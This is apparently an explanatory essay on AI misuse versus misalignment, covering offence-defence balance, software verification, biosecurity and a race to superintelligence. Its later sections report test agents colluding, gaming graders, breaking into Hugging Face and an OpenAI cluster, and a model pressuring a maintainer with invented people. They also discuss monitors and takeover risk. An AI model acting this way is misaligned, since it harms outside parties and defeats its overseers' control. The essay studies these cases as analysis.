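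Tabarrok's longest series tracks the share of the population killed in war from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies enormously from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and bombers. In biology, the price of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. He tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. Invaders must hold what they conquer, and hackers need to secure their own systems, so a technology that makes attack easier may not give anybody a lasting advantage.

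Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, welcomed the attempt to use data but gave four reasons why the war figures did not reassure him:

- Deaths do not measure the balance. A strong defence can make a war longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. Territory might be a better guide, and four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than the four strongest groups could have held 100,000 years ago.
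- A temporary advantage can be enough. People whose society has been conquered get little comfort from the conqueror's having to defend itself later.
- An AI system might not share human weaknesses. It could poison the air without needing to protect itself from the poison.
- The deadliest wars seem to have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 appear several times a century after 1600 and not at all before.

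The fourth reason is the weakest. A commenter objected that a few enormous wars dominate the figures, so an apparent rise in the worst cases does not establish a trend. O'Keefe later said the comment had moved him significantly away from this point.

The second reason is a much stronger objection to Tabarrok's case, and it applies to human attackers as well as to AI. An average over six centuries can stay flat while particular societies disappear. Tabarrok's explanation for the stability also fails for the people who matter most in the fragile-world argument, Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". These are the few who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. They have no conquests to hold and may not care about their own safety.

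Even taken at face value, the record can't rule out a rare catastrophe. No war in those six centuries killed 15 percent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation. But if the chance of such a war had been 0.5 percent every year, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of avoiding one for 600 years. That yearly risk adds up to about 39 percent over a century. The true risk was probably lower, but the absence of such a war is weak evidence of how much lower. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from one century to the next, which people who worry about AI deny.

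Tabarrok's evidence better supports the claim that cheap tools don't automatically produce attacks. Cheaper genome sequencing lets more people read DNA, but it doesn't teach them to grow a virus, and a lack of computing power probably wasn't what held most hackers back. It is therefore fair to ask anyone who predicts a sudden change which bottleneck AI removes. The misuse cases of 2026 partly answer this for cyberattacks, because AI agents supplied skilled labour that criminals had lacked. Nobody has yet shown that AI removes a comparable bottleneck in biology.

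### Three countries and a wall

An essay published in 2026 on the blog The Course Correct criticizes the idea that there is a single offence-defence balance. In its example, a country called Countryland has a rival, Nationplace, which is mountainous and easy to defend. An attack on Nationplace would cost Countryland three times what Nationplace would have to spend to stop it, a balance of 3:1. But Countryland is exposed and Nationplace has built its army for attack, so the balance is 1:6 when Nationplace attacks.

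The essay multiplies the two ratios to get a *compound* balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below one means that both countries do relatively better by attacking. Countryland faces a threefold disadvantage when it attacks and a sixfold disadvantage when it defends. Nationplace has the advantage either way, but its advantage is twice as large when it attacks. Both therefore have a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war for its own sake.

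Countryland therefore builds a wall, which improves the balance against Nationplace's attack from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3:1, and both countries now do better by defending. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of highly contagious biological weapons. It had never used them because the disease might have spread back across the border, but the wall now protects it from that risk. If the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two conflicts is √(3 × 1/50), or about 1:4, so Countryland is less safe overall even though it is safer from Nationplace.

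This works only if the wall stops germs, and the essay acknowledges that the problem goes away if enough people still cross the border. A real vaccine could have the same effect as the wall, because a state that had quietly vaccinated its own population would have less to fear from releasing a disease. Missile defences raise a similar worry, because a country that can stop retaliation has less reason not to strike first. The average of 1:4 is harder to defend, because the essay leaves open how conflicts should be combined, and a mean can easily hide the one conflict that would be catastrophic.

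Whether a technology is defensive depends on the conflict and on who has it. An AI tool that finds flaws in software protects a company that uses it on its own code and fixes them, but it helps a criminal who gets it before the company does.

A small shift towards defence could leave states worse off if attackers start with a very strong advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, both states do best when defence has a strong advantage. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they then need expensive armies to deter each other and any wars are large. A very strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars are shorter and cost less.

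These complications mostly concern rivals who might each attack the other. They matter much less for a lone poisoner or a small terrorist group, because it is clear who the defender is and nobody expects better hospitals to provoke a pre-emptive attack. Stronger defences are therefore a more dependable remedy for misuse by many individuals, which is the central concern of the fragile-world argument, than for a standoff between great powers.

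### Building defences instead of slowing AI

If people can change the balance between attack and defence, they can try to do so deliberately. Bostrom proposes *differential technological development*, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace of progress. For example, a vaccine is worth far more if it exists before the disease does.

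In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the second half of this principle into a programme called *defensive acceleration*. The idea is to speed up protective technologies so that defences are ready before dangerous capabilities spread. Much of its appeal is practical, since a slowdown requires rivals to hold back together, while a security company or vaccine laboratory can start work without anyone's agreement. Most of what it builds will also be useful even if the feared attack never comes.

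The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar policy from a very different starting point. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse, because it usually has no information about how its answer will be used. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketing department or a fraudster. They therefore think the best protection against fraudulent emails is to use AI to improve existing filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on screening people who try to buy the materials.

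Narayanan and Kapoor call their general approach *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. It includes broad measures such as protecting the free press, groundwork such as hiring technical experts into government, early-warning systems, incident reports, and help for software developers who want to use AI for defence. They expect these measures to be useful however AI develops. They would also promote competition and open models, but they concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control if they are wrong about the technology.

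"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, citing a hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases despite good results in testing. Such failures give hospitals good reason to be cautious, but a ransomware gang has no such reason to wait. If adoption takes decades for defenders and months for attackers, AI could mainly help attackers for a long time. The best reply to this objection is that some defences don't depend on every hospital adopting them. For example, a large email provider can improve its filters for hundreds of millions of people at once.

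A slowdown would shorten that period by delaying attackers. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and attackers will be capable of it in six. The hospitals are exposed for a year. If they prepare twice as fast, the exposure falls to three months. If a slowdown instead delays the attackers by a year, the exposure disappears, provided that the hospitals keep working and the slowdown does not also delay their own tools.

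Narayanan and Kapoor think that last condition would often fail. They argue that restrictions on AI would take good tools away from people who protect critical software, while determined adversaries would train their own models. This objection is stronger against some restrictions than others. A ban on models that can find software flaws would hurt defenders badly, but delaying public release while giving defenders early access would lengthen the head start described earlier.

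Some supporters of defensive technology are open to a slowdown. Bostrom calls for one in the first half of his principle. Buterin wrote in 2025 that if legal liability proved too weak a safeguard, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two at a critical moment.

### Proofs and patches in 2026

Software is the best test so far of whether defenders can keep up. The optimists' most impressive evidence comes from a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote mathematical proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of shared code that programmers use to build other software.

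Most software testing means running a program on many inputs and checking for failures. A tester can never try every input, so a flaw may survive for years. *Formal verification* proves that a certain kind of failure cannot happen on any input the proof covers, and a computer checks each step. It used to be far too expensive for most projects. Specialists spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs came to 180 million lines. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and sometimes repaired the code before proving it safe.

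Verification could get defenders to the bottom row of the table of software flaws, which ordinary bug-hunting can approach but rarely reaches, because people who find flaws one at a time never know whether another remains. A proof rules out a whole class of flaws in the code it covers, no matter how many attackers are looking or how good their tools become.

For now, the guarantees cover little software. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, which are notably harder to model. However, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the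 first published proof to cover the complete behaviour of an x86 program under Linux.

A proof also guarantees only the statement it proves, so a program proven never to crash can still show one customer's bank balance to another. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, the hard part becomes writing down what the software is supposed to do and choosing realistic assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the point holds regardless. In their example, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to formalize a piece of the company's software and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The fixes are valuable, but they do not establish that the software is now correct.

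Most defenders still rely on patches, and the strain of patching showed in November 2026, when failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the government saw no sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. But they describe an indirect connection with AI, in which AI tools find flaws, organizations rush to fix them before attackers strike, and the fixes can cause new failures.

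The number of software fixes has risen sharply. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025, according to the security firm Qualys. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, which tests clients' defences by attacking them, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. The experts said hurried patching was likely a major factor in recent tech outages, but the causes remained unclear.

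If each patch had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important at a given company, the chance of at least one such failure in a month would be about 6 percent with 60 patches and about 70 percent with 1,200. The failure rate is invented, and no company installs every patch, but a process that was safe enough at the old volume may not be at the new one. Manheim warned about this kind of fragility, in which tightly connected systems fail without any attacker.

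Companies could respond by patching fewer flaws. Researchers and companies have disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them (about 1.4 percent). A defender who knew which flaws to fix could ignore nearly all the others. But defenders learn which flaws to fix partly from attacks that have already happened, and the share of flaws exploited may rise as AI makes it easier to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

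Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who now works for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers, and that it helps companies find ten times as many flaws. She may be right, but the number of fixes isn't enough to show it, because in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model defenders find more flaws whether they are losing or gaining ground. It would be a better sign of success if strong tools searched important software repeatedly and found fewer and fewer flaws. An outage of a few hours is worth accepting if the patches prevent something much worse, but nobody yet knows how often they do.

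### Why biology may be harder to defend

A software company can send a good patch to millions of machines within hours at almost no cost, but a vaccine maker has to test its product on people, manufacture every dose and get each one injected. Nobody can rewrite the human immune system to remove a weakness. Nor can anyone prove mathematically that a biological defence will work, because biologists have no model of the human body as complete as a model of a processor.

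A defence designed after a biological attack may arrive too late, because the attack can spread by itself. An outbreak that began with 100 people and doubled every week would reach eight billion in about 26 weeks. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, so the 26-week figure is far too pessimistic as a forecast.

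Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against every pathogen somebody might design, so defences tailored to one disease leave gaps, and an attacker who can choose the pathogen will aim for one. Measures that work on many diseases leave fewer gaps. Clean indoor air and good masks, for example, hinder airborne infections even when the germ is new. If such measures lengthened the doubling time from one week to two, the imaginary outbreak would take a year to reach everyone, leaving much more time for a vaccine.

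Defenders can also act before an outbreak. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that beginners would still find the remaining work very difficult. Screening becomes less effective when people can print DNA on their own machines, and safety rules for such machines are hard to enforce, according to the essay on The Course Correct. The essay also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks that attack and defence are unequal in biology today but that new technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. The protein designs described earlier are a hopeful sign, though someone would still have to test and manufacture any resulting treatment.

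Biology therefore gives a stronger reason than software to prepare in advance, and to delay dangerous capabilities if preparation is slow. Biological attacks have been so rare that nobody has good data on how well the defences would work against a capable attacker, so they could prove stronger or weaker than expected.

### Who pays for protection

Manheim's point that firms spend too little on resilience, because others bear part of the damage when they fail, applies to defences in general. Suppose an office owner could install air filters for $1 million. The filters would save the owner $400,000 in sick leave and the rest of the city $3 million by slowing an epidemic. They are worth having for the city as a whole, but the owner would lose $600,000 by buying them. Similarly, a small company has too little incentive to secure its computers if criminals would use them to attack others.

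Narayanan and Kapoor point to many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, in which firms competed by neglecting safety and left others to bear the consequences. Customers could rarely judge how safe a product was. Markets sometimes reward caution. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well, while Cruise lost its licence after deploying more aggressively and fell behind. But a self-driving car crash is easy to trace to a company. Social media companies have faced less pressure because researchers still dispute how much harm their products cause.

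Misuse of AI is probably more like social media than cars in this respect. After a break-in, investigators may never learn which model the attacker used, and the victim may blame only the attacker. So the company that could have prevented the harm most cheaply has little financial reason to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor favour rules that make firms pay for the harm their products cause, along with inspections and safety standards.

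Such rules work less well for protection that has no ordinary customers. A company that develops a vaccine against a disease nobody has yet made can sell it only to governments, and earns nothing if they lose interest, as Leahy says they did after COVID-19.

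## Is misuse or misalignment the main danger?

A vaccine protects people whether the pathogen came from a terrorist or from an AI system that nobody controls. Most other safety measures address mainly one of these dangers. Filters that block dangerous requests from customers don't stop a model from misbehaving inside the company that built it, and a model that does what its user intends will do so for a malicious user too. People who disagree about whether misuse or misalignment is the main danger therefore often want different things from companies and governments, though Nielsen thinks the question is secondary.

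### Nielsen's argument, premise by premise

Nielsen's 2025 essay has the subtitle "reconsidering alignment as a goal". Its argument rests on four premises:

1. Deep understanding of nature gives people the power to do great harm as well as great good.
2. Unrestricted AI systems are easier to build than aligned ones.
3. Building one aligned system does not stop other people from building different ones.
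4. Alignment makes AI more attractive to customers and governments, which speeds up its development.

If all four are true, alignment work brings dangerous capabilities closer without keeping them out of dangerous hands.

The history of physics supports the claim that understanding is dual-use. Quantum mechanics led to computer chips, new materials and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World?*, Nielsen pointed out that physicists discovered the neutron only 13 years before the bombing of Hiroshima, and doubted that they had anything like it in mind. Understanding alone did not give everyone a bomb, though, because bomb materials stayed scarce.

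Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems are easier to build because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal that developers can check against the world. An aligned system also needs restrictions, and people disagree about what those should be. A national military, for example, is unlikely to accept the limits of a consumer chatbot. Restrictions are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who needed only a few hundred dollars to adapt an open-weight model so that it gave far more help with pandemic pathogens.

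This premise is true of refusals but doubtful for alignment in the broader sense. A cult that wants to end the world needs an AI that reliably does what its users intend, and so does a hospital. Making a model pursue its user's aims at all may be the hard part, and adding refusals may be comparatively easy. If so, the premise is weaker than it looks, but the overall argument is stronger in one respect, because research that makes AI more reliable for hospitals also makes it more reliable for cults.

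The claim that one aligned system does not stop others is hard to dispute. The American, Russian and Chinese armed forces would each align an AI with different aims. Nielsen thinks that without new forms of governance, such systems would come into conflict unless a single organization gained totalitarian power. He compares the problem to fire. A safer match would not be enough to make a city safe from fire, because safety also depends on the buildings, the wiring and the fire brigade. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and lost another $55 billion to fire, together about 1.9 percent of its GDP.

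### How an alignment technique helped start a race

Nielsen argues that alignment speeds up AI, using the example of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict the ratings, and the original model then learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano began developing the technique in the mid-2010s to align AI with what people want. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history, and its success helped set off a heavily funded race to build superintelligence.

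The example is good evidence that an alignment technique can also be a commercial breakthrough, but we can't infer from it how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. Companies had strong reasons to make their chatbots polite and might have found another method within a year or two. Also, not all alignment research helps sell products. For example, a test that reveals a model's hidden dishonesty may delay a release.

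Whether alignment work does net harm depends on how much it reduces the danger from misalignment and how much it raises the danger from misuse by speeding up development. Suppose misaligned AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and misuse has an independent 20 percent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. If alignment work halves the danger from misalignment and changes nothing else, the total falls to 28 percent. Faster development would cancel out that gain if it raised the danger from misuse from 20 to about 29 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show that the acceleration would have to be substantial, and nobody has measured it.

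### The power matters more than who holds it

Nielsen argues that the danger lies in the power AI confers, whether humans or out-of-control machines wield it. An AI takeover is one example. Readers often summarize him as saying that the real danger is misuse, not rogue AI, but he writes that he is "emphatically not" saying that AI will stay under control or that only misuse worries him. In a footnote he concedes that "misuse" is in some sense literally accurate, but he thinks it misses the point, because how people deal with misuse strongly affects the risk from rogue AI, and vice versa.

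Nielsen has two objections to making rogue AI the centre of the debate. Many people find a machine takeover implausible and then dismiss every catastrophic risk from AI. Others accept the danger and work on alignment, assuming that safety means control. Nielsen compares them to a swimmer with weak arms who takes up weightlifting, which helps at first but eventually slows down a swimmer who focuses on nothing else. He accepts that a safe superintelligence would have to be aligned. But companies already pay well for alignment work because it improves their products, so he thinks one more person would do more good by working on governance, defences or a slowdown. He says many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

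Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that if a single superintelligent system comes to dominate the world, almost everything depends on whether it is aligned, which would make alignment the goal. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal and that the market would supply plenty of it. He also thinks alignment work has probably made a single dominant system less likely, though if one does come, it will come sooner. His reply is weak where it assumes the market will supply the alignment needed, because companies will pay for the alignment that customers notice, and that may not be the kind that keeps a superintelligence under control.

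### Which disaster would come first

Leahy does not regard human attackers as the main danger, although his account of the fragile world relies heavily on them. He told the Future of Life Institute podcast that human misuse of AI is "the least worst scenario that still ruins everything". He starts with it because people find it easy to accept. When he asks people in security and intelligence how they would defend against an enemy with 100 perfectly loyal sociopaths, each as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, they say they could not.

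The officials' reaction proves less than Leahy suggests. He first describes an AI of roughly average human intelligence that has read every book and runs quickly in many copies. The officials were reacting to a much more capable system, so their alarm is little evidence about the weaker one.

Leahy himself expects AI to cause a disaster even if no one uses it maliciously. He thinks companies will keep making their models more general and capable, while people use them for office work and programming without much trouble. Then he expects the systems to suddenly start taking actions that nobody intended or can explain. He expects this to kill people before the misuse scenario can occur, so he considers a world that lasts long enough for catastrophic misuse to happen one of the luckier ones.

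Leahy thinks training gives models preferences that developers neither choose nor see. When his company, Conjecture, asked two of OpenAI's language models for random numbers, one spread its choices fairly evenly, while the other put almost all its probability on two numbers. Presumably no one at OpenAI had meant to teach it that preference. Leahy's team first blamed RLHF, but OpenAI says that model had not been trained with it. The finding shows that training can produce unintended preferences, but not that it can produce goals a model would kill for.

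Christiano, who developed RLHF, is also more worried about AI systems than about their users. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of his lectures in Toronto that November: "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He means that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and that even a US president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military.

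Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If both figures cover the same twelve months, they imply about a 30% chance that such a system would take over if it existed. These figures are one expert's judgements and are not drawn from a dataset.

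Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that models can recognize a test and change their behaviour to suit it. A model that behaves well in tests may therefore behave differently elsewhere.

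If Leahy is right that misalignment will cause a catastrophe before misuse does, it is the more urgent danger but not necessarily the larger one. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of an AI takeover and, if that does not happen, a 50 percent chance that misuse ruins civilization later. The total risk is 65 percent. Preventing the takeover would reduce it to 50 percent, and preventing the misuse would reduce it to 30 percent. If the chance of a takeover were 90 percent, preventing it would be far more valuable than preventing misuse. Leahy's ranking therefore depends mostly on his belief that a takeover is very likely, which sceptics reject.

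### Barak's hot mess

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that one danger stands out. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) imagines that the arrival of powerful AI has gone very badly and considers possible causes, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a small group's seizure of power, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian states. If things do go badly, Barak's best guess is a "hot mess", in which no single event is to blame.

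One version begins with job losses that turn the public against AI. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and a panicked US government bans the general release of new models. Development continues in secret for military purposes and AI research, and China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. Misuse is only one step in this sequence, and most of the damage comes from how governments react.

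Barak wants restrictions to be narrow and to address specific, measurable risks, because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Broad limits on who may use the best AI would hinder terrorists, but they would also concentrate power in a few governments and companies. In computer security, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, so he would give at least as much attention to equipping defenders as to blocking attackers. He is less sure about biology, where he favours restricting what models will answer so that there is time to build better defences.

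On alignment, Barak thinks that today's models show *bounded misalignment*. A model may cheat on a task or break obvious rules to finish it, but the failure is still related to the task, and the model isn't secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If this is right, developers can use one model to monitor another, because the two have different instructions and no common plan. He admits that this may change as models improve, especially once they help to build their successors. Over ten generations, misalignment would fall to about 35 percent of its original level if each generation were 10 percent less misaligned than the last, but would grow to about 2.6 times that level if each were 10 percent more misaligned. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but he regards the question as open.

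### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Two incidents in July 2026 partly tested these views. In both, AI agents attacked outsiders nobody had told them to attack.

OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on several models and intended each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the tests.

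The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its targets were impossible to break into by the permitted route, and agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat by fooling the automatic grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active in the group soon joined the attack, although their written reasoning showed that they recognized it as outside their task. Some took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tests, because the results would help the others.

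OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained limited private data. A few days later, they gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company says no customer data was affected. The agents gained nothing from this, since many already had answers that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, and they kept going to defeat a further check that OpenAI had never installed. A few agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical.

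METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made frequent mistakes. The broad outline is well supported, but some of the details may be wrong.

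### The test of Claude Mythos 5

The other incident happened at AISI, the British government institute. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which models tried to solve a computer security challenge. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several attempts nearly succeeded.

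Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such behaviour in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21 percent. This is not a good estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. Errors in some of the instructions also led agents to think they could not succeed within the rules. The runs were not independent either, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

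*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation to examine whether the model had the excuse of thinking everything was a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. AISI (2026) reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when researchers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which is the reason Christiano distrusts good results.

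Anthropic had already found other cases. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models were told they had no internet connection, but a setup mistake had given them one. These cases are less troubling than the AISI incident because the models had better reason to believe they were in a simulation, but they still make it hard to attribute the July attacks to one company's bad luck.

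### What the incidents change in the dispute

The incidents show that AI can be dangerous even without malicious users. AISI concludes that harm may also arise when capable agents inside research organizations go beyond what anyone authorized. Nielsen would agree, since the same abilities could serve a human attacker, and OpenAI expects others to use comparable abilities deliberately. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

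They are much weaker evidence for an AI takeover. The agents were trying to pass tests, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they wanted lasting power over people. This fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment. But having bounded goals did not stop the agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents with different tasks formed a common plan that their developer had not noticed. This casts doubt on Barak's assumption that two models with different instructions will not collude. However, OpenAI's monitoring models later proved very effective at recognizing the activity in the records. OpenAI had not been running its current monitoring on those tests, but says it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

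That gap also counts against Nielsen's claim that the market supplies plenty of alignment. After the incident, OpenAI ran the same kind of test and found that the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company had put its strongest protections where customers would benefit and left them out of an internal test. A team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorized activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp its significance. The market may supply plenty of the alignment that customers can see, but it undersupplies alignment inside laboratories, which looks a lot like the non-market safety work that Nielsen wants more of.

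By the end of 2026, human misuse had still done far more recorded damage than misalignment. Criminals and spies had used AI to steal millions of records, while the July incidents caused little lasting harm. But past damage is a poor guide to which danger will be worse, because one successful AI takeover would be worse than any number of thefts.

### Aligned AI as a defender

Another reply to Nielsen is that aligned AI can protect people from the AI that others build. Barak argues that if intelligence grows with compute, and responsible actors have far more compute than criminals, then defenders will be able to outthink attackers in many fields. Nielsen supports defensive acceleration himself and does not deny that AI can help, but he worries that defence might fail in one field, and that a single recipe for ruin would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

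Alignment is also valuable because defenders need to be able to trust the AI they use, a point Nielsen's argument tends to leave out. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule this out. They could not have done the work in the time available without AI, and a more trustworthy model would have made them better defenders, whoever the attacker was.

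Solving alignment would not remove the danger of misuse, because even a perfectly aligned AI cannot stop a weapon that has no counter. Alignment makes some defences possible, but whether they are enough depends on the offence-defence balance.

### Which measures help with which danger

Misuse and misalignment can be hard to tell apart once trouble starts. Christiano warned that an AI system working against a government could recruit human allies and exploit their quarrels. Gibbs quotes him as saying that a person on the street could not tell whether AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. Officials would have to respond before they knew whether the problem was misuse or misalignment, so it helps to know which measures work against both.

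| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on customers' requests | Large, while the developer keeps the weights | Small |
| Keeping a model inside the company | Large, until someone steals or matches it | Small, and fewer outsiders can spot problems |
| Training models to stop when a task is impossible | Almost none | Removes one motive for breaking rules |
| Monitoring what agents do | Catches abusive customers | Catches attacks nobody ordered |
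| Protecting weights from theft | Keeps them from attackers | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Stronger defences in software and biology | Makes attacks harder | Limits what a rogue system can do |
| Slowing development | Gives defenders time | Gives alignment researchers time |

Some measures that reduce one danger increase the other. To prevent a government from using AI to seize power, a developer might train its models to refuse unlawful orders or even to expose them. Barak objects that this would give models the independence to overrule people, and he does not want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself when to leak secrets. He would rather give courts, legislators and journalists strong AI tools so that humans can check the government's power.

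Open-weight models present a similar conflict. They let outsiders test a model thoroughly and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, so Nielsen somewhat reluctantly favours them, with low confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If the problem is the power AI confers, publishing the weights of a very capable model gives that power to everyone, including the people he fears most.

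There is more agreement about securing the laboratories. Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Patel explains that Christiano fears China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and that the companies could not then risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. People worried about misalignment therefore have as much reason to want the weights secured as people worried only about misuse.

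Nielsen also thinks a pause or slowdown is worth working on, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reaches the same conclusion from the Hugging Face incident. People can therefore support a slowdown without agreeing on whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger, but they do have to agree on what to slow. A halt to public releases would keep new models from many would-be attackers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

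## Why developers race and when they would slow down together

The heads of several leading AI companies say that development may need to slow down, yet their companies keep building stronger models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual explanation that no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by competing whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither competed. If AI development works like this, goodwill will not end the race. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued in March 2026 that the incentives may favor cooperation more than a prisoner's dilemma implies.

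### A race with two stable outcomes

Carlsmith imagines that you live in one of two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. You put the chance of human extinction at 50 percent if your country builds it first and 60 percent if the rival does, because you trust your own country's safety work more. If neither country rushes, you put the chance at 10 percent.

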